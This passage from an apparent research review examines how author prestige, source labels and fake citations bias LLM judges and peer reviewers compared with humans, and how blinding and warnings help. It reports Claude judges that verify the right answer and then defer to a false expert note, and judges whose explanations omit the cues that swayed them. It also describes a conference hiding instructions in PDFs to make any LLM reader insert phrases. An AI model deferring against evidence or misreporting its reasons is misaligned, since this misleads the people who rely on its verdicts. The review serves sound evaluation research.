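The strongest challenge to the prediction comes from judges that can check the facts themselves. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) asked four judges to decide whether an AI agent had completed its task. The judges had the full record of the agent's work and tools to run code, inspect files and query databases. The researchers then added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts.

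This cue is stronger than a name or a job title because it includes an opinion on the point at issue. In a related test, a note that mentioned a source but gave no opinion had about as much effect as filler text of the same length. When the note gave an opinion, it had the most influence if it came from an expert and the least if it came from another LLM judge.

Some of Brown and colleagues' results fit the prior-and-reading account. Judges changed fewer correct verdicts on software fixes, which they could check by running tests, than on file-management tasks, though the researchers didn't measure how easy each task was to verify. The two open-weight judges also changed fewer verdicts when they investigated for longer, but Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed more. Judges may take longer over harder cases, so this doesn't prove that investigating made the Claude models more suggestible.

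The Claude judges' errors are harder to reconcile with this account. In 67% of Sonnet's wrongly changed verdicts and 75% of Opus's, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then sided with the expert. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had transferred correctly but still failed the agent. A prior should have had almost no weight against evidence that clear. Brown and colleagues compare this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with views stated in the prompt.

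A better test of the prediction would be to score each paper many times without author details and measure how much the model's scores vary. If the account is right, adding an institution should change the scores most for the papers whose scores varied most. The experimenter could also ask the same model to estimate the score of an unseen paper from each institution. Those estimates should predict which institutions raise the scores of real papers and which lower them.

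### Why names often matter less than institutions

Labels for gender and ethnicity usually have smaller effects than labels for prestige or education. In the experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues, swapping "educated" and "uneducated" moved Qwen3-235B's verdicts on stories by 74 points and Claude 3 Haiku's by 65. Swapping "male" and "female" moved no model's verdicts by more than 6 points, and swapping "Black" and "White" moved none by more than 8.

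Howell and colleagues suggest that post-training is responsible. Developers have obvious reasons to train models not to discriminate by sex or race, but much less reason to train them not to favor Harvard over Bridgewater State. Running the same audit on a model before and after post-training would test this conjecture by showing whether the effect of names shrinks while the effect of institutions stays the same.

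The best support comes from decisions about people. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions, changing one detail of an application at a time to find details that affected decisions but that the models seldom gave as a reason. All 22 gender effects they found favored women, and all 21 race and ethnicity effects favored minorities, by between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. This looks more like overcorrection than old prejudices simply absorbed from training text, which should have pushed decisions the other way.

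There are other possible explanations. The gender associations may be weaker to begin with, as the gender gap in the CVs was much smaller than the prestige gap. A judge might also reasonably treat education, but not gender, as relevant to the quality of an answer. And the conjecture is hard to reconcile with Macharla Vasu and colleagues' suggestion that safety training partly hid the preference for prestigious institutions that they found in soft ratings. If they are right, post-training has affected prestige bias too.

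### Verdicts that change without comment

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran an earlier version of the label experiment with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and checked whether the judges' explanations mentioned the labels. GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 62% of the time when it was labelled "expert" and the second "unknown source", and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped, a shift of 18 points. The table shows the shift toward the higher-status label in each comparison.

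| Labels compared | GPT-4o, factual answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, factual answers | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert over unknown | 18 | – | – | – |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human over LLM | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| LLM over unknown | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

With only 100 pairs per comparison, the smaller shifts could be due to chance, but all of them are in the same direction. None of the judges' explanations mentioned a label. They cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, even when swapping the labels had reversed the choice.

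The experiment gave the judges little opportunity to report that the labels had influenced them. The prompt asked for the verdict before a brief reason, and a model writes its output in order, so the reason could not influence the verdict. For factual answers, the prompt also told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, which encouraged reasons based on those criteria. Most verdicts stayed the same when the labels changed, so in those cases there may have been no influence to report.

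The 2026 follow-up used the same format and found more varied results. On factual answers, the education label appeared in 76% of Qwen3-235B's explanations and 2.5% of GPT-4o's. On stories, where the label moved Qwen's verdicts by 74 points, it appeared in only 13% of Qwen's explanations. Ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen's explanations of factual verdicts, though swapping the ethnicity labels shifted those verdicts by just 3 points. How often a judge's explanations mention a label is therefore a poor guide to how much the label affects its verdicts.

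### Reviews that discuss affiliation openly

Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that models sometimes treat an author's university as a good or bad sign in their reviews and reasoning. The table gives five examples, each with the score the same model gave the same paper when it was attributed to a different institution.

| Reviewer | Institution | Remark, in summary | Score | Score under another institution |
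|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Lagos | May lack resources | 6 | 8 (Peking) |
| QwQ 32B | Carnegie Mellon | A good sign | 7 | 6 (Gondar) |
| QwQ 32B | Savannah State | Perhaps not a top institution, but that shouldn't matter | 7 | 8 (Tsinghua) |
| QwQ 32B | Savannah State | The same remark | 7 | 6 (ETH Zurich) |
| QwQ 32B | MIT | A good sign | 7 | 8 (Savannah State) |

In the third and fourth rows, QwQ used the same words to set aside Savannah State's reputation, but the paper scored lower than under a famous institution in one case and higher in the other. In the last row, QwQ called MIT a good sign but scored the paper lower than it did under Savannah State. In other reviews, QwQ wrote that it was confident in its assessment partly because the author was from MIT.

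These are selected examples, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues don't report how common such remarks were. A single pair of scores also can't show that affiliation caused the difference, because ratings often changed even when one famous university replaced another.

These reviewers may have mentioned the cues more often than the judges in *The Silent Judge* because they wrote before giving a rating. Macharla Vasu and colleagues asked for strengths and weaknesses first, and QwQ also reasons at length before it answers. But writing first didn't lead every reviewer to disclose its preferences. Gemini's reviews sometimes listed a lesser-known university as a concern but never mentioned a prestigious one, although Gemini had the strongest preference for prestigious institutions in the hard ratings.

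### Auditing by reading explanations

An auditor who only reads explanations will miss some biases, because a model can give a respectable reason for either decision. In one example from Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing debts that were too high for the applicant's income, and approved the other, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

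The auditor may also suspect the wrong model. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 did so in 6%. But Grok sometimes mentioned demographics to dismiss them as irrelevant to the loan. Searching for such remarks would make Grok look far more biased than GPT-4.1, when the search would mostly be measuring how often each model mentions race.

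A reliable audit therefore has to change the cue and compare the scores. Reading explanations is still an easy way to find cues worth testing, such as Gemini's comments about resources at lesser-known universities. Once a comparison has revealed an error, the explanations can also show how the judge made it. Only the written explanations showed Brown and colleagues that the Claude judges had found the right answer before deferring to the expert.

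## How do LLM reviewers compare with human peer reviewers?

Famous names seem to sway human reviewers much more than LLM reviewers. The evidence on how institutions affect human reviewers is too mixed to say whether people or LLMs are more biased by them. When people and models judge the same text under different source labels, sometimes the people react more and sometimes the models do.

Bias is harder to test in human reviewers than in models. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* gives some of the reasons: authors usually can't submit a paper to two places at once, and researchers can't freely tamper with a process that careers depend on. Controlled experiments are therefore rare, and those that exist often cover a single journal or conference and sometimes contradict each other.

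*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an early experiment in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published papers to the same journals under invented names and institutions. Editors or reviewers recognized three. Eight of the other nine were rejected after full review, often for serious flaws in method. But Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any papers under the original names, so nobody knows how many would have been rejected anyway.

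### A Nobel laureate's name

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) solved this problem by sending one new paper to hundreds of reviewers. Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, two economists at Chapman University, had written it. Smith won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. (They are also co-authors of the study.) The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and showed each of them Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

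Some invitations named the author. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 28.5% when it named Inoua and 30.7% when it named nobody. People who accept because of the author may also judge the paper differently, so the main comparison uses only the 313 reviewers whose invitations named nobody. These reviewers saw an author's name only on the manuscript, if at all. The table shows their recommendations.

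| Name on the manuscript | Reject (%) | Major revision (%) | Minor revision (%) | Accept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.6 | 18.6 | 38.2 | 20.6 |
| None | 48.2 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 1.8 |
| Inoua | 65.4 | 24.8 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Reviewers rejected the paper 26 percentage points less often when they saw Smith's name than when they saw no name, and 17 points more often when they saw Inoua's. They also rated Smith's version higher on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions.

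The penalty for Inoua may be smaller in ordinary single-blind review, where reviewers often know the author's name before they agree to review. Reviewers who accepted an invitation that named Inoua were milder than those who learned the name later. Among the first group, Inoua no longer did significantly worse than an anonymous author, but Smith's advantage remained.

Huber and colleagues suggest that reviewers assumed a paper by Smith must be good. They think reviewers were unlikely to be trying to please a Nobel laureate, because the reviews were anonymous. The experiment can't show how large the effect would be for other papers. Few authors are as famous as Smith, and about half the reviewers who saw no name rejected this paper, so it was a borderline case, where a name can make the most difference.

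### Famous surgeons and planted errors

Kanu Okike and colleagues ran a similar test at an orthopedic journal between 2014 and 2015. They sent reviewers an invented study of communication and safety in surgery, supposedly by two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that 87% of reviewers recommended acceptance when they could see the authors' names and 68% when they couldn't. The groups had 62 and 57 reviewers, respectively, according to Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016). Reviewers who saw the names also rated the paper about one point higher on a ten-point scale.

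The manuscript contained five subtle errors. Veeva's *Testing for the presence of authorship bias in peer review*, the trial's registration, predicted that reviewers would find fewer of them when they saw the famous names, but reviewers found the same number whether or not they saw the names. Alharbi likewise found that an author's institution made no significant difference to how well LLM reviewers spotted planted errors. Perhaps fame changes how reviewers value a paper but not how closely they read it. But Okike's reviewers found fewer than one of the five errors on average, so famous names could not have lowered that number by much.

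Okike and colleagues did not test a version of the paper with obscure authors' names on it, so their reviewers could have been kinder to any named author, well known or not. The harsh treatment of Inoua in the later experiment makes that less likely.

### Institutions

Smith and Inoua had the same employer, so the experiment could not measure the effect of an author's university. Tomkins and colleagues tested that effect at WSDM 2017, a computer science conference. They randomly divided its reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see who the authors were, and assigned two reviewers from each group to each of 500 papers. They then tested whether the reviewers who saw the authors were more likely to favor certain papers than the blind reviewers' scores would predict.

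Seeing who the authors were multiplied the odds of a positive review (the number of positive reviews divided by the number of negative ones) by 1.58 for papers from a top university, 1.63 for papers by a famous author and 2.10 for papers from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. Multiplying the odds by 1.58 would raise a 30% chance of a positive review to about 40%.

These estimates may be too high. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, point out that blind scores are a rough measure of quality. At WSDM, two blind reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. If papers from top universities are better on average, blind scores will capture only part of this difference, and the statistical test may attribute the rest to the university's name. In simulations with no bias, the test could report bias at least half the time, instead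 of the intended 5%.

Reviewers could also request papers, and those who saw the authors' names requested papers from top universities and companies more often. The two groups of reviewers may therefore have differed in their interest in these papers. Stelmakh and colleagues claim only that the test couldn't establish that the bias at WSDM was real.

A much larger experiment, reported in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, found almost no status bias. In late 2019, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate one abstract each. The abstract appeared to come from a leading US university such as Harvard, a lower-status US university or a lower-status university in another country. Across all six fields, any plausible difference in the average score was less than 0.3 points on a scale from 4 to 20.

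The scientists also said whether they would open the full paper and whether they would accept it for a selective conference. Of 36 comparisons in individual fields, two were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. One of these showed the opposite of a prestige bias, with political scientists less willing to accept the abstract when it came from a leading university.

Nielsen and colleagues note that these ratings had no consequences and that only about 7% of the scientists they contacted took part. Those most prone to status bias may have declined. They also describe an earlier study by Ross and colleagues of 13,000 abstracts submitted to the American Heart Association for places at a meeting. When reviewers could see who the authors were, acceptance rates rose more for prestigious US institutions than for others. Reviewers may care more about institutions when making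 a real selection, or the scientists who answered the survey may have been unusually fair.

### People and models on one scale

An odds ratio also allows a rough comparison with LLM reviewers. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, 66 reviewers rejected Inoua's version and 35 didn't, so the odds of rejection were 1.89. For Smith's version, the odds were 23 to 79, or 0.29, so the odds ratio is about 6.5.

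Howell and colleagues found that a model rejected 6.7% of papers overall, with a gap of 0.5 percentage points between famous and lesser-known universities. Half the papers with named authors came from each group, so the two rejection rates must have been about 6.45% and 6.95%, which gives an odds ratio of 1.08.

The table compares the experiments. Each ratio shows how much the higher-status cue improved the odds of a favorable verdict. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published figures, except for Nielsen and colleagues, who used 99%.

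| Experiment | Comparison | Odds ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | Laureate or little-known co-author | 6.5 | 3.5–12 |
| Huber and colleagues | Laureate or no name | 3.2 | 1.8–5.8 |
| Okike and colleagues | Famous surgeons or no names | 3.1 | 1.2–7.9 |
| Tomkins and colleagues | Top company, visible or hidden | 2.1 | 1.3–3.4 |
| Tomkins and colleagues | Famous author, visible or hidden | 1.6 | 1.1–2.5 |
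| Tomkins and colleagues | Top university, visible or hidden | 1.6 | 1.1–2.3 |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Leading or lower-status US university | 0.9–1.1 | 0.7–1.4 |
| Howell and colleagues (GPT-4o-mini) | Famous or lesser-known university | 1.08 | 1.0–1.2 |

The cues in the first and last rows differ too much to conclude that people are six times as biased as models. A Nobel laureate is a much stronger cue than an unknown author at Harvard. Smith was also an expert on the paper's subject and had really helped write it, while Howell and colleagues used invented authors.

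The papers under review also differed in how close they were to rejection. The finance paper was borderline, while GPT-4o-mini reviewed ten published articles that it rarely rejected, so a small penalty was unlikely to change its verdict. The same happens with human reviewers. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that hiding authors' identities lowered the ratings of the most-cited research groups but hardly changed how many of their papers were accepted, mainly because many scored above the acceptance threshold either way.

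Odds ratios correct for some of this difference in rejection rates, but they can still understate a strong effect on a few papers. Suppose a model never rejects nine of ten papers and rejects the tenth 67% of the time, for an overall rate of 6.7%. If an obscure university doubles the tenth paper's odds of rejection, the model will reject it 80% of the time. The overall rate rises only to 8.0%, and the odds ratio for all ten papers is 1.2 instead of 2. Huber and colleagues used a single paper, so their result was not diluted by papers the model never rejects.

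The GPT-4o-mini results also may not hold for other models. In the audit by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, institutions affected Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite about twice as strongly as GPT-4o-mini.

A fairer comparison would use similar cues for models and humans. Zhao and colleagues compared an author with more than 100,000 citations to a little-known one, which is close to the contrast between Smith and Inoua. In the four models that responded to this difference, the distinguished author scored higher by 2% to 6% of the scale. If the human recommendations are scored from 1 for "reject" to 4 for "accept", Smith's version averaged 2.57 and Inoua's 1.47, a gap of 37% of the scale.

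The result is similar when reviewers see a famous name without a citation count. Huber and colleagues' human reviewers scored the version with Smith's name higher than the anonymous one by 27% of the scale. In the April 2025 experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, top economists' names raised models' ratings by at most 8% of the scale.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast because models tend to score papers within a narrow range, and the human figures come from only one paper. But the difference is large in both comparisons, so it is reasonable to think that fame sways people more than it sways these models.

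The same can't be said of institutions. The human results range from no detectable effect to an odds ratio of about 1.6, which may be inflated. The experiment by Nielsen and colleagues was also too imprecise to rule out a bias as small as GPT-4o-mini's. A difference of 0.28 points is 1.8% of the scale used in that experiment, while GPT-4o-mini's penalty for a lesser-known university was less than 1% of the scale it used.

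Several LLM reviewers also became stricter or more lenient when the prompt included any author, whereas human reviewers at WSDM who saw who the authors were gave about the same average score as those who didn't.

### The same text for people and models

Giving people and models the same material avoids most of these problems, but the experiments that do this vary source labels, citations or wording rather than an author's prestige.

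*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 150 health questions with answers by professionals or GPT-4o. Each answer was labelled, sometimes falsely, as written by a human or generated by AI. Forty people each rated their trust in 12 answers on a five-point scale. Their ratings averaged 3.80 for answers with the human label and 3.67 for those with the AI label. Answers that GPT-4o had actually written averaged 3.85, compared with 3.62 for the professionals' answers, so the label affected trust less than who actually wrote the answer.

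Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated the same material. All of them gave answers higher trust ratings when the answers carried the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant. Sun and colleagues show the models' scores only in a chart, so it is hard to say whether the label affected the models more or less than it affected people.

A further test suggests that the models penalized the AI label more than they rewarded the human one. When the label was the meaningless "[TAG]", their trust scores were closer to those for the human label. The human participants never saw this version, so the test doesn't show whether they did the same.

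Sun and colleagues also compared how people and models reach their ratings. Eye tracking showed that people looked at the label more when it was "human" and at the answer more when the label was "AI". For six models whose internal workings they could inspect, they measured attention, the weights that control how much each earlier word contributes to the next output. Per word, the models gave more attention to the label than to the answer, especially when the label was "human". They also spread probability more evenly over the five possible scores when the label was "AI", which means their ratings were less certain.

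The resemblance doesn't show that people and models judge in the same way. The models often attended most to the meaningless label, so strong attention to a label doesn't mean that it is informative. Sun and colleagues caution that a model's attention isn't equivalent to a person's gaze and doesn't establish what caused a rating.

In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, people reacted to authorship labels far more than models did. The researchers asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy, such as claiming that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw either no labels or a single label repeated on every comment, which attributed it to a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance.

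Labels hardly affected ratings of sound comments. But people rated flawed comments labeled "human" 3.35 out of 5, compared with 2.53 for those labeled "AI" and 2.40 for those with no label. The label "human with AI assistance" raised ratings of flawed comments as much as "human" did. People who saw either of these labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which fits the idea that they checked the reasoning less carefully.

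The three models showed no significant difference between any two labels, but the table shows that this doesn't make them better judges of logic. The models' averages cover all labels, as does the figure for people's ratings of sound comments, which barely varied between labels.

| Judge | Sound comments | Flawed comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no label | 3.84 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
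| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |
| People, "human" label | 3.84 | 3.35 | 0.49 |

People who saw no label distinguished good reasoning from bad better than any of the three models, but those who saw the human label did worse than all three. The design may have contributed to this, because each person saw the same label 32 times, while the models assessed each comment separately. The comments were also short, and a label has no obvious bearing on whether an argument is valid.

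In Haverals and Martin's test of literary style, by contrast, swapping the authorship labels on Queneau's exercises moved models' choices more than twice as far as people's. Chen and colleagues found that fake references could sway both people and models. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, some models gave correct answers much lower marks when the answers were hedged, while hedging hardly affected people's marks. A model may therefore resist one cue better than people do and another cue worse.

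### One model's error, repeated

Even if a person and a model were equally biased on average, replacing many people with one model would change who bears the cost. Reviewer i's score for a paper can be written as:

score = quality + shared bias + individual error

Reviewers make different errors, which partly cancel when a conference averages several scores. Tomkins and colleagues calculate that going from one reviewer to four would raise the reliability of WSDM's scores from 0.38 to 0.63, and that six would raise it to 0.71. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the reviewers share. If every reviewer adds half a point for a Nobel laureate, the average will be half a point higher, even with a hundred reviewers.

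Human reviewers have shared biases too, as the reaction to Smith's name shows, but they also disagree a great deal. Tomkins and colleagues cite an experiment at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which suggests that only 38% to 64% of the accepted papers would get in if the committee chose again. A paper with an unlucky set of reviewers may therefore do better elsewhere.

When the same model does all the reviewing, the reviews share its particular biases. Running it four times averages out the randomness in its answers, but not the effect of a particular name on a particular paper. Popov's results suggest that such effects can be much larger than the average.

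Suppose each human reviewer independently rejects 30% of good papers from obscure universities because of where they come from. A good paper from such a university, sent to three journals with one reviewer each, has a 2.7% chance (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) of being rejected by all three for this reason. If all three journals instead use a model that always rejects the same 30% of these papers, the average rejection rate is unchanged, but the chance of being rejected by all three rises to 30%.

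Real review falls between these extremes because human reviewers share some prejudices, models give varying answers, and most journals still leave the decision to people. But people increasingly use the same few models. Howell and colleagues cite an estimate that LLMs may have substantially modified up to 17% of the sentences in reviews at leading computer science conferences, and a trial at ICLR 2025 in which 27% of reviewers updated their reviews after feedback from an LLM. Using several models would help only with errors they don't share, and all nine models that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested favored prestigious institutions.

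### The missing comparison

None of these experiments had human and LLM reviewers assess the same papers under prestigious and obscure names. Nahar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheong and colleagues on how an author's demographics affect the way people and models judge writing, but demographics are a different cue from prestige.

A direct comparison would use papers near the acceptance line, all unpublished so that the models couldn't have seen them in training. Each would carry a famous author's name, an obscure one or none, and separate versions would vary the institution. People and models would fill in the same review form. The study would compare how the two groups react to a cue, since models may be more generous or use a narrower range of scores than people even without a cue.

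The models' half of this experiment would be easy to run, but recruiting enough human reviewers would be hard. Huber and colleagues sent 2,011 invitations without an author's name to get the 313 reviews in their main comparison, all for one paper. At that rate, twenty papers would take about 40,000 invitations, and adding versions that vary the institution would take more.

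## Does hiding identity or instructing the judge remove the effect?

Hiding who wrote a paper removes the effect of the author's name and institution if the model can't work them out. This is hard to ensure, because models sometimes recognize a paper and many status cues are part of the text itself. Warning a judge about a particular cue helps in tests but leaves many errors, and averaging several models removes only the biases they don't share.

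### What conferences and journals do now

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI-26, a large artificial-intelligence conference, used a system built on GPT-5 to review all 22,977 papers in full review, alongside human reviewers. The conference used double-blind review, so the papers weren't supposed to name their authors. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so a status cue could still affect the comments but couldn't raise an AI rating above an acceptance threshold. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who answered a survey agreed that the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

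*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomized trial at ICLR 2025 in which an LLM gave feedback on more than 20,000 human reviews, about an hour after the reviewer first submitted each one. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it. ICLR is also double-blind, and the model didn't decide which papers to accept, so an author's prestige had little opportunity to affect the outcome.

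ICML 2026, another leading machine-learning conference, banned some reviewers from using LLMs and let others use their own to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared the two policies in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. Among papers whose authors agreed to either policy, the organizers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. The acceptance rate was 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6.

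This result is reassuring about the average effect of allowing LLMs, but the experiment didn't test prestige bias, because ICML hides authors' names from reviewers and the experiment didn't vary them.

Reviewers also didn't always follow the policies. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. Some may therefore have asked a private chatbot, whose settings the organizers couldn't check, to assess a paper. If the chatbot searched the web, it could have found a version with the authors' names on it.

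Leading economics journals use Refine, the reviewing tool that prompted Popov's experiments. Rousseau (2026), in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements*, told American Economic Association members that the association's journals would use Refine on papers that had received, or were close to receiving, a revise-and-resubmit invitation. The tool checks for technical mistakes and doesn't assess a paper's importance. Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the (Refine) equilibrium* (2026) quotes the company's announcement that the Econometric Society has adopted the tool too.

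Rousseau's announcement doesn't mention removing authors' names. The American Economic Review, the association's flagship journal, uses single-blind review, according to its *Editorial Policy*, so referees see those names. The model may see them too, unless someone removes them before a manuscript goes to Refine. The narrow task should limit the harm, since Alharbi found that an author's institution had no significant effect on how well models spotted errors. The journal also lets referees use AI if they disclose it and choose a tool that won't train on the manuscript. A referee who uploads the file unchanged could reveal the author's name to a model while asking it for a much broader judgment.

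### Blinding a paper for a model

If blinding is complete, a famous author and an unknown one get the same treatment by construction, because the model receives the same text. To get close to that, an organizer would need to:

- Delete names, affiliations and email addresses from the title page and page headers.
- Delete acknowledgments, grant numbers, and links to personal websites or code repositories.
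- Rewrite self-citations in the third person, so that "our earlier work" becomes "Smith's earlier work". Deleting the whole reference list hides more, but it also stops the reviewer from checking how the paper relates to previous research.
- Give the file a neutral name and clear its metadata, such as the author field in a PDF.
- Start a new conversation for each paper, with no account details or chat history, and keep the model from finding a public copy of the paper online.

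It is safest to check the text the software extracts, because a model can read things in a file that a person doesn't see. ICML 2026 used this to catch reviewers who broke the ban. Kim and colleagues explain that the organizers hid instructions in each PDF telling any LLM to include two particular phrases in its output. The organizers flagged about 1.5% of roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. An author's name in hidden text could reach a model in the same way.

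Double-blind rules alone don't guarantee that submissions are anonymous. At AAAI-26, a second model screened the finished reviews for problems, including signs of an author's identity, and people inspected the ones it flagged. They found several papers that revealed their authors' identities through acknowledgments or links. The screening model was given only the reviews, so it could easily have missed a paper whose review didn't mention the identifying detail. It also checked for judgments biased by gender or geography, but it could also miss these, because judges often don't mention the cues that sway them.

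### When the model recognizes the paper

Howell and colleagues removed the authors' names from the ten PNAS papers in their study, but GPT-4o-mini could still identify who wrote six of them. The model had no internet access, and the papers came out after its training ended. Howell and colleagues attribute the recognition to earlier versions of the papers and media coverage, which had put the titles and authors into the training data. They kept altering the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer name anyone.

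Six out of ten is probably too high for ordinary submissions, since papers in a prominent journal attract more attention than most. With only ten papers, the true rate even for papers like these could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Still, the result shows that deleting the author line can fail to hide the authors whose names matter most. Well-known researchers are more likely to have had their work discussed online before they submit it.

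Altering titles and abstracts works in an experiment, but a conference has to review abstracts as submitted. It can at least ask the model who wrote each paper and send those whose authors it identifies to human reviewers. A model that can't name the author may still associate the paper with a particular laboratory, so a stricter check would give it a list of ten institutions, including the right one, and measure whether it picks correctly more than a tenth of the time.

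Web search can also reveal who wrote a paper. The AAAI-26 system searched for related work when judging a paper's significance. Biswas and colleagues told it to use only published work and disregard preprints. This would discourage it from relying on a preprint of the paper under review, but it could still read one that appeared in the search results.

### What blinding leaves in the text

Blinding can't remove the citations a paper needs or the confidence of its wording. A reviewer should consider both to check whether claims have the sources they need and whether the author claims too much.

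Style is also hard to hide. Popov notes that text written by an LLM has recognizable phrases and rhythms, and may carry an invisible watermark. A judge that prefers predictable wording could therefore favor text from its own model family even without a label. Popov also cites a 2026 study by James and Kjorstad, which found that people think more highly of economics papers formatted with LaTeX, the typesetting software common in mathematical fields.

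An organizer could convert every paper to the same format and have a model rewrite it in a uniform style, as Chae and colleagues did with research proposals. Uniform formatting is fairly safe, but rewriting a technical paper is riskier because a small change in wording can alter a theorem or turn a cautious claim into a bold one.

### Telling the judge to ignore the cue

An organizer can usually delete the author's name, which is more reliable than telling the model to ignore it. Instructions are more useful for cues that have to stay in the text. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* tested them on two such cues, fake citations and confident wording.

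Yin and colleagues tried two methods of reducing bias. The first adds a warning to the judge's prompt. For citations, the warning is that judges tend to favor answers with academic sources or scholarly language, and that an answer can be correct without them. In the second, self-debiasing, the judge gives a verdict, examines it for signs of a named bias, then decides again with its own analysis in view. The researchers also tested having a separate model, trained to detect bias, examine the verdict instead.

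The table shows how often each judge picked the correct answer.

| Judge | Cue on the wrong answer | Standard prompt (%) | Warning (%) | Self-debiasing (%) | Separate critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fake citations | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 81.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Fake citations | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 77.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Fake citations | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Confident wording | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.0 |
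| gpt-oss-120b | Confident wording | 92.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 91.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Confident wording | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 91.6 |

The warning worked best against fake citations, though Gemma still chose the wrong answer a quarter of the time. The standard prompt already told the judges to avoid "any potential bias" and be objective, so a general appeal to fairness isn't enough. Naming the cue and explaining why it might mislead seems to help.

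Self-debiasing helped more consistently across the seven biases studied, which included preferences for longer answers and for whichever answer comes first. It improved results in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, by up to 15 percentage points. It helped less with citations because the judge often justified its first verdict. Of Claude's 106 initial errors on the citation questions, self-debiasing corrected 28 and the warning corrected 62. In a typical failure, Claude's analysis identified the source as fake and the claim as false, but concluded that the original verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

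An organizer may not know which bias to name. When Claude was told to look for "any systematic bias", its accuracy on the citation questions was 80.8%, only 2 points higher than with the standard prompt. Giving it definitions of all seven biases raised its accuracy to 84.4%, as much as naming the right one did.

The warning adds almost no computation because it only lengthens the prompt. Self-debiasing requires three requests instead of one, although reusing the model's stored computation for the earlier text can reduce the extra processing.

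These gains are hard to interpret because the tests also made the correct answers sound casual or hesitant. The warnings cover the changes to both answers, so the results can't show whether the judges stopped rewarding the citation or stopped penalizing the hesitant answer.

The warning may also make judges overcorrect, which these tests can't detect. The fake citations were always on the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected any answer with a citation would have scored 100%. Some of the improvement from the warning may come from a rule like that, which would be harmful in peer review, where most references are genuine. A fairer test would include correct answers with real sources and change one answer at a time.

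The study didn't vary authors' names or institutions. The limited evidence on instructions about identity is discouraging. Howell and colleagues cite one study in which fairness instructions often reduced bias only superficially and became unreliable in realistic settings, and another in which bias persisted across several prompting strategies. A model can also fail to apply a correct principle it has written out, as QwQ may have done when it wrote that Savannah State's reputation shouldn't matter.

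### Fixed scoring criteria

Asking a reviewer separate questions about a paper's proofs, experiments and clarity might reduce the influence of a general impression of the author. The AAAI-26 system works roughly this way, examining a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn and then combining its findings.

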